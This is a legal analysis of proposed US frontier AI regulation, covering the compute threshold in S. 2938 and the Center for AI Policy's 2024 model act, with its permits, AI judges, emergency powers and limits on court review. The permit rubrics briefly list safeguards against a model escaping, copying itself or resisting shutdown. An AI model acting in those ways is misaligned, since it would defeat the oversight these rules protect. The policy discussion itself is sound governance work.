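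### How much a 10^26 threshold still covers

All of these duties depend on the compute threshold, which covers fewer models than its drafters must have expected. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). If S. 2938 had been in force, Anthropic could have released those models without joining the program, handing over any weights or risking a fine.

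On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, in which a developer refines the model's behavior, and that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers "most" of the models, including some that advanced the frontier, and does not rule out that the largest used more. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10^26 for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. So the threshold may cover a developer's biggest models while missing others that are nearly as capable.

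The gap will widen as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that new techniques that arrived in 2026 gave about three times as much capability per operation. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would then take 10^26, which is just outside the bill because it covers only systems trained with more than 10^26. If a gain of that size arrived every year of the program's seven-year life, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2,000. Gains may well be slower or faster, but with any steady improvement, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

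In 2023, the Center for AI Policy urged that the oversight body adjust its thresholds as algorithms became more efficient. S. 2938 allows the Secretary to propose a new definition by rule, but the rule has no effect until Congress approves it by joint resolution. That is about as hard as passing a new law, since it needs both chambers and normally the President's signature. The sponsors evidently knew that algorithmic efficiency would matter, because they told the Secretary to address it in the plan for permanent oversight.

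Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and so favor the richest laboratories, and that it is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercuts the second argument. If most of a leading developer's models used less than 10^26 operations, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below those models. The concern about smaller developers remains, and it is stronger for a bill with a $1 million daily minimum than for one with a sliding scale.

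The threshold is also hard to enforce. S. 2938 requires only covered developers to provide information, so a company that puts its total at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duty to show the Department its records. Outsiders can't easily check the total. Nesov, for example, had earlier estimated one family of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but revised the estimate after Kaplan's article. The bill also doesn't explain how to count operations. Developers sometimes continue training an existing model, or train a smaller model on a larger one's output, and the bill doesn't specify whether the earlier or larger model's operations count toward the total. Requiring a short report on training runs above a lower figure, such as 10^25, would deal with much of this without extending the whole program to smaller companies.

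None of this makes the threshold unlawful, because Congress may draw a rough line and courts rarely strike down an economic regulation for covering too little. A number also gives developers clear notice, unlike a definition based on "high levels of performance", such as the one in Warner's S. 5061. Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it in November as a basis for voluntary limits by the companies. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a statute that relied on loss alone would miss dangerous abilities gained at that stage.

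## The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act: scored permits and panels of judges

The Center for AI Policy's first model act, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would create the kind of licensing system that S. 2938 leaves out. The developer of a powerful model would need separate permits for its hardware, its training run, the finished weights and the release. A panel of three judges would score each application. The group first posted the text in March 2024 as the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), linking it to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI risk. It formally announced the act on April 9 in a *Release* (2024) and invited congressional offices on its *Model Legislation* (2024) page to use all or part of it.

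The provisions below come from *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. It quotes or paraphrases most of the draft. The act would set up an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an Administrator whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years.

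### The concern tiers

The act sorts AI systems by how much concern they raise, and gives the agency starting definitions that it can later change.

- Low-concern systems have no capability likely to pose a major security risk. At first, this tier covers anything with fewer than 10^24 operations in its final training run, and its developers owe the agency nothing.
- Medium-concern systems have a small chance of acquiring such a capability. The tier starts at 10^24 operations. A developer must register its training plan in advance, including the maximum computing power, the location and the system's purpose, and then test the system every month.
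- High-concern systems have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. These need permits.
- Extremely high-concern systems get their own, much stricter rules, which the agency would write later.

A developer whose medium-concern system scores 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the act must stop training and report to the agency, because the system now counts as high-concern. This test catches a capable model that took little computing power to train, which the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 would miss. But ordinary models would eventually reach 80% on a fixed set of 2024 benchmarks. Some model is also always at the frontier, so the frontier test would require its developer to get permits even if nobody had found anything dangerous about it.

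A developer that trains a model in several stages could also argue that the phrase "final training run" covers only the last stage.

The agency can fix such problems by rule, whereas the Energy Department would need a joint resolution of Congress to change the definition in S. 2938. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that existing law makes it hard for agencies to update definitions quickly. After *Loper Bright*, an express power to redefine the tiers is much safer than an ambiguous term that the agency hopes to interpret broadly.

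The Administrator must review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz objected that the Administrator should also check whether each threshold is still necessary. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued more broadly that the act has a "one-way ratchet" that makes rules easy for the Administrator to tighten but hard to loosen. As training methods improve and old models become commonplace, the agency would be left handling permits for a growing number of systems that are no longer a concern.

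### Four permits and their scores

For a high-concern system, each permit covers one specific thing, and a substantial change means a new application.

| Permit | What it covers | What requires a new permit | What the judges score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of computing hardware | Substantial changes or additions | Identity checks and controls on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
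| Training | One planned system | Features missing from the original permit | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, a plan to halt if the predictions fail, a compute budget and schedule, protection against the model's escape, detection of intruders, a plan for keeping officials informed |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | A different set of weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
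| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Substantial changes to the model or its users | Evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", traceability, limits on use in countries without adequate AI safety laws, control of later modifications, monitoring and shutdown, the model's ability to advance AI or copy itself, direct risks such as bioweapons and hacking |

For every permit, the judges would score the applicant's plans for insurance or other ways to mitigate risk and for detecting and reporting incidents. They would also score its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to successfully execute the plans". The agency could demand outside audits, security testing, limits on computing power, watermarks or insurance, and would have to explain why it left out any precaution on the act's list.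 The act leaves the agency to decide how many points each factor carries and how many an applicant needs.

Requiring four separate permits lets the government stop a dangerous project before anyone trains the model. But a developer could buy the hardware, spend heavily on training, and only then learn that it can't release the result, because a training permit doesn't guarantee a deployment permit. It is also unclear when a change is large enough to need a new permit. Mowshowitz could not tell what counts as a "feature", and wondered whether the word might cover a new button in a chat window but not a faster model, although speed matters more for safety.

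The act's grandfather clause would help companies with existing systems, because the new licensing law would not shut down products already on sale.

The act's fast track offers a form of less than two pages for certain uses, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Chilson had described the act as governing AI "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe (2024), the group's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that it explicitly exempts benign systems like weather models. On Mowshowitz's account, both Chilson and Green-Lowe overstate. A small weather model would fall in the lowest tier and need no permit, while a very large one would still require an application, though only the short form.

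Mowshowitz thought the fast track should depend on a system's capabilities rather than its purpose. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he published, argued that training a model for a narrow purpose might produce broad capabilities. Forecasting supply and demand accurately, for instance, could require modeling much of the world.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, would score badly on the deployment rubric. Their developer can't trace users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent modifications or shut down copies. Mowshowitz judged that such a model would completely fail five of the eight considerations. But the act forbids automatic determinations and requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development fairly, a duty that Green-Lowe also cited in his letter. A refusal based only on the failing scores would therefore be easy to overturn. The agency could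 still refuse a permit if it considered the benefits and explained why the risks outweigh them.

The agency would have 12 months to define extremely high-concern systems and 30 months to write the conditions for deploying them. It would have to consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there are mathematical proofs of its alignment, and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate itself, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought no system in this tier could meet these criteria with known methods, so the permit would amount to a ban. Congress may ban a product, but writing the ban into the statute would be more honest, and safer in court, than leaving an agency to impose it through criteria that no applicant can meet.

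### From application to court

The Administrator appoints human officials called AI judges. The agency randomly assigns three of them to each application, and private technical evaluators help them assess it. The panel can approve the application, refuse it, impose conditions or ask for revisions. It has 60 days to decide, but the act anticipates that the agency may lack the capacity to meet that target.

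A developer that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a fixed appeals board, which may consider the issues de novo when it sees fit, and can then sue. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards because it gives a company several chances to win approval, even though approving a dangerous model is the worse mistake. Robins noted that the act partly addresses this by giving a second official in the agency standing to contest decisions that are not cautious enough.

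No step inside the agency is clearly a trial-type hearing. Mowshowitz's review mentions no witnesses, no cross-examination and no requirement to decide "on the record", so the panel's work would probably count as informal adjudication, even if its members are called judges. De novo review by the board would give the developer a fresh decision, but not necessarily a chance to question the evaluators whose scores led to the denial. The APA's ban on private conversations with decision-makers wouldn't apply to informal adjudication, so a rival's lobbyist or a White House aide could call a judge about a pending permit unless another rule forbade it.

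As Mowshowitz observed, the scoring factors imply that following the rules does not by itself entitle anyone to a permit. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a first-time applicant would therefore have only a weak constitutional due process claim to a hearing.

The 60-day target may not protect against delay, because courts don't always enforce such deadlines. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day statutory deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to order a decision, because that would merely have moved one company ahead of the others in the queue. The federal appeals court in Denver, by contrast, held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) that a court must enforce an absolute deadline set by statute. The 60-day target is hardly absolute, since it allows a shortage of staff as an excuse.

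A developer that is refused a permit also has to wait for the outcome of its appeals, because training the model anyway is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Yet using or improving a frontier model without ever asking for a permit is only a misdemeanor. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive for reckless developers not to apply.

### Whether Congress would be giving enough guidance

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not hand it to an agency. Congress may let an agency fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. A developer could argue that an act with no pass mark lacks such a principle.

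The Supreme Court most recently stated the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had required telephone carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It set no maximum rate, and in early 2022 the commission charged carriers 25.2% of the relevant revenue. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the limits of its authority. The statute did both. It required payments to be "sufficient" for the program, which set a floor and a ceiling, and it defined which services and customers the fund could support.

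The model act clearly states a general policy of reducing major security risks from frontier AI, but the limits it places on the agency are harder to find. The goal of reducing risk gives the agency a reason to ask for more precautions but doesn't set a point at which it must stop. The Court in *Consumers' Research* also stressed that the FCC had to satisfy every statutory condition before it subsidized a service. The model act's rubrics instead list factors to score, so a panel could approve an applicant that did badly on several of them or refuse one that did well on most.

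The Court has also asked whether a statute allows courts and the public to tell if the agency has followed the law. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called this requirement "ascertainability". Suppose the agency refuses an applicant with 68 points because it has set the pass mark at 70. Nothing in the act would show that 70 was too high. The agency's own rules can't supply the missing limit, because the Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by restraining itself.

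Even so, the permit system would very likely survive a nondelegation challenge. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld radio licensing under a standard of "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which is much vaguer than the act's rubrics. Drafters could remove most of the remaining doubt by adding a sentence that limits the agency to precautions that are necessary, and no stricter than necessary, to keep a defined risk below a defined level.

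The tier for extremely high-concern systems is more open to legal challenge, because Congress would be letting the agency decide which models to keep off the market, perhaps indefinitely. A court might well uphold it by reading it narrowly. In the 1980 *Benzene* case, the Supreme Court avoided a similar problem by requiring the workplace safety agency to find a significant risk before it could regulate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also discusses the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. The act plainly authorizes permits, so the doctrine is a much smaller threat to the basic permit system than to an aggressive use of this tier.

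The use of private evaluators raises a related objection, because the Constitution also forbids Congress to give private parties the power to govern. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated the figures behind the carriers' payments. The Court accepted this because the FCC supervised the company and could revise its figures before they took effect. On that reasoning, the panel may rely on outside evaluators as long as the judges can reject their scores. The arrangement would become vulnerable to challenge if overworked judges, with 60 days per application, approved the scores without checking them.

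### Explaining a score to a court

If a refused developer sued under the APA, the agency would have to show that its score was reasoned rather than arbitrary, and the total alone wouldn't show that. The panel would need to explain why a security plan earned four points rather than eight, and the agency would need to explain why security carries the weight it does.

The weights matter because a high total can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a rubric has ten factors worth ten points each and a pass mark of 70. An applicant that scored eight on nine factors and zero on protection against theft would get a permit with 72 points, while a competitor that scored 6.9 on every factor would be refused with 69. The competitor would have a good argument that the agency had ignored an important part of the problem. This is the legal case for replacing some points with hard requirements, as Mowshowitz wanted.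 A minimum score on each critical factor would also help.

Courts have rejected licensing criteria that an agency couldn't justify. For nearly three decades the FCC favored applicants for broadcast licenses who promised to manage their own stations. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), the appeals court in Washington held the preference arbitrary because the agency had no evidence that it produced better stations. The model act's factor for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" could face the same challenge. The agency would need some evidence that good forecasters also run safer projects, even if it seems reasonable that a developer who understands its models can predict them.

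The agency would have a large advantage on technical questions. The Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", and a judgment about whether a model is robustly aligned is certainly such a prediction. A carefully explained low score would probably stand even if respected researchers disagreed with it.

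Choosing panels at random makes consistent decisions harder. One panel might give an application 74 points and another 66, and a developer that reapplied after a refusal would draw new judges. An agency that treats similar cases differently has to explain the difference, so published decisions and a board willing to correct outlying scores would be important. The scores would at least make the inconsistency visible. If officials only had to decide whether approval serves the public interest, a developer would struggle to show that they had treated a competitor more leniently.

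### Flexible judgment and favoritism

Mowshowitz made a good case for giving officials discretion, though he was uneasy about it. Developers can game a purely technical rule. If officials may not consider whether a laboratory is acting in bad faith, they have to write rules strict enough to control the worst laboratory, and responsible laboratories must then follow the same rules. Officials who can use judgment can require less of careful developers than of careless ones.

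But the same freedom lets them reward friends. Mowshowitz warned that the reputation factor could lead to denying Elon Musk a permit or excluding newcomers. Chilson objected that the agency could "arbitrarily condition" permits. Newcomers have more reason to worry, because a firm that has never trained a frontier model has no forecasting record, little reputation and probably fewer resources, however good its safety plan is.

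Events since 2024 have made this worry more concrete. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models were export controls, according to the Center for American Progress, and in August Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Even a loose rubric would be an improvement for developers, since officials would have to publish their criteria and give a score, though a determined administration could still mark down a company it disliked.

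Courts can police favoritism to some extent. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), an applicant for an Atlanta liquor license alleged that she had met every requirement but that the city had refused her without giving a reason, under a custom that let aldermen decide who got licenses in their wards. The federal appeals court that then covered Georgia held that due process requires ascertainable standards and a decision based on them. The act's agency could satisfy that rule by publishing its rubrics. A developer that suspected the scores were a pretext would have a harder time challenging them, because judges normally look only at the agency's record and require a strong showing of bad faith before they look beyond it.

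A better draft would drop the word "reputation" and keep the rest of the factor. Resources and abilities are common license criteria. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, requires reactor applicants to provide information on their technical and financial qualifications. Reputation is only what other people think of the applicant. A documented record of past violations, incidents and broken commitments would give officials most of what they need to identify a careless laboratory, and the applicant could contest each item.

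The agency's funding could also bias its decisions. Chilson argued that the agency would have a reason to impose fees and fines because they would fund it. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a labor agency to keep the penalties it collected, partly because the judge who heard contested cases had no stake in the money. The AI agency's judges would probably pass the same test if their pay didn't depend on fees or fines, but paying all revenue to the Treasury would be simpler.

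### Who appoints the judges and who can overrule them

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution divides federal officers into two classes. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that judges inside an agency can be officers, whom agency staff cannot appoint. An administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life for misleading clients about a retirement strategy. Commission staff, rather than the commissioners, had chosen that judge. The Court held that the judge was an officer because he held a continuing office with significant authority, such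 as the power to take testimony, run trials and rule on evidence. Lucia was therefore entitled to a new hearing before a different judge.

The model act's judges would probably be officers as well. They may not run trials, but they would decide whether companies can train and sell their most valuable products. The act has the Administrator appoint them, which is valid if the Administrator heads a department. The Court held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that a freestanding agency counts as a department. An experienced political operative whom Mowshowitz consulted thought that creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. If Congress followed that advice and put the program inside the Commerce Department, it would also have to let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the judges. Otherwise every refused applicant could demand a new panel.

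Even if the judges are validly appointed, someone above them must be able to reverse their decisions. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021) concerned a system that looks much like the model act's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, hundreds of administrative patent judges, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, sit in panels of three to decide whether existing patents are valid. One panel ruled against Arthrex, a medical device company, and no Senate-confirmed official could overturn the ruling alone. The Court held, five to four, that officers appointed this way could not have such unreviewable authority. It then voted seven to two to let the director of the patent office review the judges' decisions, as SCOTUSblog's *Justices Scale Back “Unreviewable Authority” of Administrative Patent Judges*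 (2021) reported.

Under that rule, the model act's appeals board is the weak point. If the Senate confirmed the board's members, their power to decide cases afresh would provide enough supervision of the panels below. If it didn't, and no one else in the agency could review the board's decisions, the members would be in the same position as the patent judges. Mowshowitz describes no step at which the Administrator reviews those decisions. The later suit in court wouldn't solve the problem, since Arthrex could also appeal to a court and the Constitution requires supervision within the executive branch.

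Random selection of panels makes the judges more independent, which slightly weakens the government's defense. Justice Thomas (2021), dissenting in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc*, argued that the patent judges were inferior officers because the director could choose who heard a case and could add members to a panel for a rehearing. The model act's Administrator couldn't choose the panel. But the majority focused on the power to reverse a decision, so random selection shouldn't be a legal problem as long as the Administrator or a Senate-confirmed board has that power.

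A court that found a violation would probably do what the Supreme Court did in *Arthrex* and keep the panels while allowing the Administrator to overrule the board. The permit system would continue, but the Administrator, a political appointee whom the President could dismiss at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, could rule against a developer that had won before both the panel and the board, or rescue a favored developer that had lost before both. Congress can't remove that power entirely, but it could require the Administrator to rely only on the evidence the panel had and to publish written reasons for each reversal, so that a court could compare them with the reasons for the original decision.

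## The 2024 model act's emergency powers and its limits on courts

In an emergency, the 2024 model act would let the President and the agency's Administrator halt frontier AI work without consulting the act's permit panels or appeals board. Several other clauses would make the agency's rules harder for courts and Congress to overturn, even when there is no emergency.

### What officials could do in an emergency

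When the Center for AI Policy announced the act, Green-Lowe said that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency." Under section 16, the President could declare an emergency because of a national security risk related to AI. According to Mowshowitz, officials could then:

- put existing permits on hold;
- order a halt to activities involving frontier AI;
- impose safety precautions;
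- take possession of a model's weights;
- restrict the supply or use of computing hardware;
- declare a general moratorium;
- take any other action "consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk.

The act mentions an imminent danger only for the last of these powers. To impose a general moratorium, the President would apparently need only the declaration, not a finding that any particular model is dangerous. Even a developer with a valid permit and a clean record would have to stop.

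Anyone who ignores an emergency order and fails to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, the same penalty as for training a model after a refusal. The words "within their power" matter for open models, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Mowshowitz thought the penalty was probably fine, since prosecutors would have to prove a knowing or open violation.

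He describes no hearing or special court review for emergency orders, so a developer would have to rely on the APA. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA doesn't cover the President, so a developer couldn't challenge the declaration itself as arbitrary, but it could challenge the Administrator's orders. A developer charged with disobeying an order could also argue in its defense that the order was unlawful, because section 703 of the APA allows that defense unless Congress has provided an adequate and exclusive way to sue beforehand. Few executives would rely on this defense, because they would risk ten years in prison if it failed.

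The word "deems" would weaken review further. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA dismissed an employee after he told the agency that he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone when he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply under the APA, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims. The model act gives judges somewhat more of a standard, because the action must fit the statute and address an imminent risk. Changing "deems necessary" to "finds necessary, on the basis of evidence" would remove most of the doubt about judicial review.

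A developer might also suspect that the emergency was a pretext for punishing it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) found few examples of agencies giving national security reasons for decisions that courts review under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which did not involve that test, the Supreme Court upheld a travel ban that challengers blamed on hostility to Muslims. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed officials had contrived it. A developer would probably need evidence as strong as that in the census case, which would be hard to find if the Administrator didn't have to write down reasons.

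### How an emergency would end

Most presidential emergencies today fall under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The President declares an emergency and names the statutes whose special powers he intends to use. The emergency expires after a year, but he can renew it each year by notifying Congress. The emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran is still in force. Congress can end an emergency against the President's wishes only by passing a joint resolution, which he can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and the attempts to override him failed.

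Under the model act, an AI emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Supporters would need a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, whereas under the 1976 law opponents normally need two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency. The model act's limit is much stronger and is probably the best feature of its emergency section.

The one-year limit on emergencies has a gap. Unless the act forbids it, the President could let one emergency lapse and declare another the next day for the same reason. A single year is long enough to ruin a company whose main product is a frontier model, so the act should bar a new declaration that rests on substantially the same facts. It should also require the agency to return seized weights and restore suspended permits when the emergency ends.

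Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency and acknowledged that a government with emergency powers has a reason to create emergencies. He supported the section anyway because he saw no acceptable alternative. He argued that if a President believed an AI system posed an imminent threat to the country, asking Congress to pass a law would take too long. He also thought that the government can already shut down a dangerous project in practice, and that it is worse to use such a power under another name. A reader of his review wondered whether officials would fire missiles into Google's data centers and argue about the law afterward.

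There is a good legal case for putting the emergency power in a statute. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) because no statute authorized the seizure. A President who seized a developer's weights today without a statute would face the same objection. He might instead stretch a law written for something else, much as the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Mowshowitz's argument supports an emergency power in general, but it doesn't explain why this one needs a moratorium without findings or a prompt hearing.

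### Whether Congress can declare its intent to delegate broadly

The clauses on courts and Congress are in section 6, which covers the agency's rules. Chilson posted six paragraphs of the section online and described them as an attempt to escape every check from Congress or the courts. He called the act the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. Mowshowitz, who had initially skipped the section, went back to test Chilson's claim clause by clause.

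One paragraph of the model act is headed "Major Questions Doctrine", after the doctrine under which courts hesitate to find an extraordinary power in vague statutory language, even if the words could cover it. The Supreme Court has used it to block several large programs. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the EPA force a national shift away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt.

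The latest major case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used the law to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. The law gives the President a long list of powers over foreign property and trade, but it never mentions tariffs or duties, and the majority refused to read a power to tax into "regulate".

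Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the six justices as sharply fractured on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The passage on emergencies is therefore not a majority holding, although Roberts noted that the Court had already rejected a similar argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*. An agency defending an AI emergency order still shouldn't expect urgency to persuade a judge to read its powers generously.

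The model act's paragraph states that Congress intends the agency to reduce major security risks using "any and all of the methods described in this Act", and directs courts to interpret the act broadly. It also tells the agency to develop "comparative expertise" in judging AI risks. This looks like a response to *West Virginia*, where the Court doubted that Congress would give a policy choice to an agency without such expertise. A reader of Mowshowitz's review explained the paragraph as Congress confirming that it intended such a broad delegation.

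The agency hardly needs this help for the methods that the act names. The text expressly provides for permits, seizures of weights and a general moratorium, so a court doesn't have to guess whether Congress meant to allow them. The one-year limit also helps the agency, because Roberts contrasted the tariff claim with other trade laws in which Congress had named the power and capped its size or duration.

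The paragraph would give much less support to a power that the act doesn't name, because it covers only the methods "described in this Act" and so adds little to the catch-all for other emergency actions. Courts also don't treat a general instruction to read a law broadly as a source of new powers. Congress told courts to construe the federal racketeering law liberally, but in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993) the Supreme Court said that such a clause can help resolve an ambiguity but not create one.

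If the Administrator responded to an emergency by charging developers $1 billion for each large training run to discourage such runs, a court would very likely see the charge as a tax that Congress had not authorized, given *Learning Resources* and the fact that the power to restrict hardware doesn't mention charges. The government would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), which upheld license fees on imported oil. The statute in that case let the President take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports that threatened national security, and the model act's catch-all is worded much the same way. But the tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* explained *Algonquin* partly by the fact that another part of the same section of the trade law refers to duties. The model act's list of emergency powers includes no comparable reference.

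A court is more likely to uphold an unlisted measure when it resembles the agency's usual work. The D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Transportation Security Administration could require masks on public transport during the pandemic under its broad powers to deal with threats to transportation safety and security. By the same reasoning, a court might let the AI agency order a laboratory to disconnect a model from the internet, even if the act does not list that step.

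Mowshowitz conceded that the language should make readers uncomfortable. He defended it by arguing that Congress can't revisit the subject every time the technology changes. That is a fair argument for flexible powers, but a longer list of named measures would give the agency more legal protection than a general statement of intent.

### The burden of proof for challenging a stricter rule

When the agency makes a definition or scoring criterion stricter, another paragraph would bar courts from weakening or setting aside the change without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded his authority. This standard requires showing that a claim is highly probable, while most civil cases require showing only that it is more likely than not.

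If the Administrator lowered the registration threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 operations without answering any of the objections that developers had submitted, a court applying the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test would probably send the rule back for a better explanation. Under the act, the developers would instead have to show that dropping the rule was highly unlikely to create a major security risk, which is very hard to prove about models that nobody has built yet. The clause also doesn't specify whether they could present new evidence in court. If they couldn't, they would have to get all of it into the agency's record while the rule was still a proposal.

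The developers might do better to argue that the Administrator had exceeded his authority. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court observed that an agency exceeds its power by acting improperly as well as by acting outside its jurisdiction. A rule adopted without the required notice, or without any reasons, could therefore count as exceeding authority. Judges who disliked the clause would probably welcome that reading, which would restore much of the ordinary test. The government would object that it leaves the clause with little effect.

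Mowshowitz at first expected a judge to laugh at the clause. He used Google's AI model Gemini to help him read the act, and its answer was that courts would respect the clause. In the end he was uneasy but willing to accept it, because it is narrow and leaves two grounds for challenge.

Gemini was probably right about most cases. Congress created APA review by statute and can restrict it the same way. Congress already requires clear and convincing evidence elsewhere. Since 1996, a state prisoner who asks a federal court for release has had to meet that standard to rebut the state court's factual findings, and federal courts apply the rule routinely.

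Congress has less control over questions of law. The extent of the Administrator's authority is mostly a legal question, which evidence doesn't settle. In *Microsoft v. i4i*, a 2011 patent case, Justice Breyer wrote that the clear-and-convincing standard applies to facts and not to law. After *Loper Bright*, judges would insist on deciding for themselves what the act allows. Congress might be able to require some deference, since *Loper Bright* rested on the APA, but it would have to write that requirement much more plainly.

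Constitutional claims are even better protected. The Supreme Court requires very clear language before it will find that Congress has barred courts from hearing them, and the clause doesn't mention them. If a developer claimed that a stricter rule violated the First Amendment, a court would almost certainly apply the ordinary constitutional test. A court would also be reluctant to apply the burden in a criminal trial. In *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made defendants prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were mentally unfit to stand trial. An engineer facing 10 years in prison for training a model without approval could cite that case if prosecutors tried to make him prove that the model wasn't dangerous.

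The clause applies to the agency's rules but not to its decisions on individual permits, so a developer who was refused a permit could still sue under the ordinary test. But the panel would score the application under rules that the developer could hardly challenge. The clause also doesn't protect changes that loosen a rule, so a safety group could challenge those under the normal standard. A reader who commented on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, another posting of Mowshowitz's review, called the rulemaking procedures "extremely unusual" and counted at least 50 provisions in the act without precedent in federal law. More broadly, the reader objected that a statute with so many untested ideas could fail in too many places.

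### Congress's power to reject rules

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies send new rules to Congress, and a major rule normally can't take effect for 60 days. If Congress rejects a rule by joint resolution, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it.

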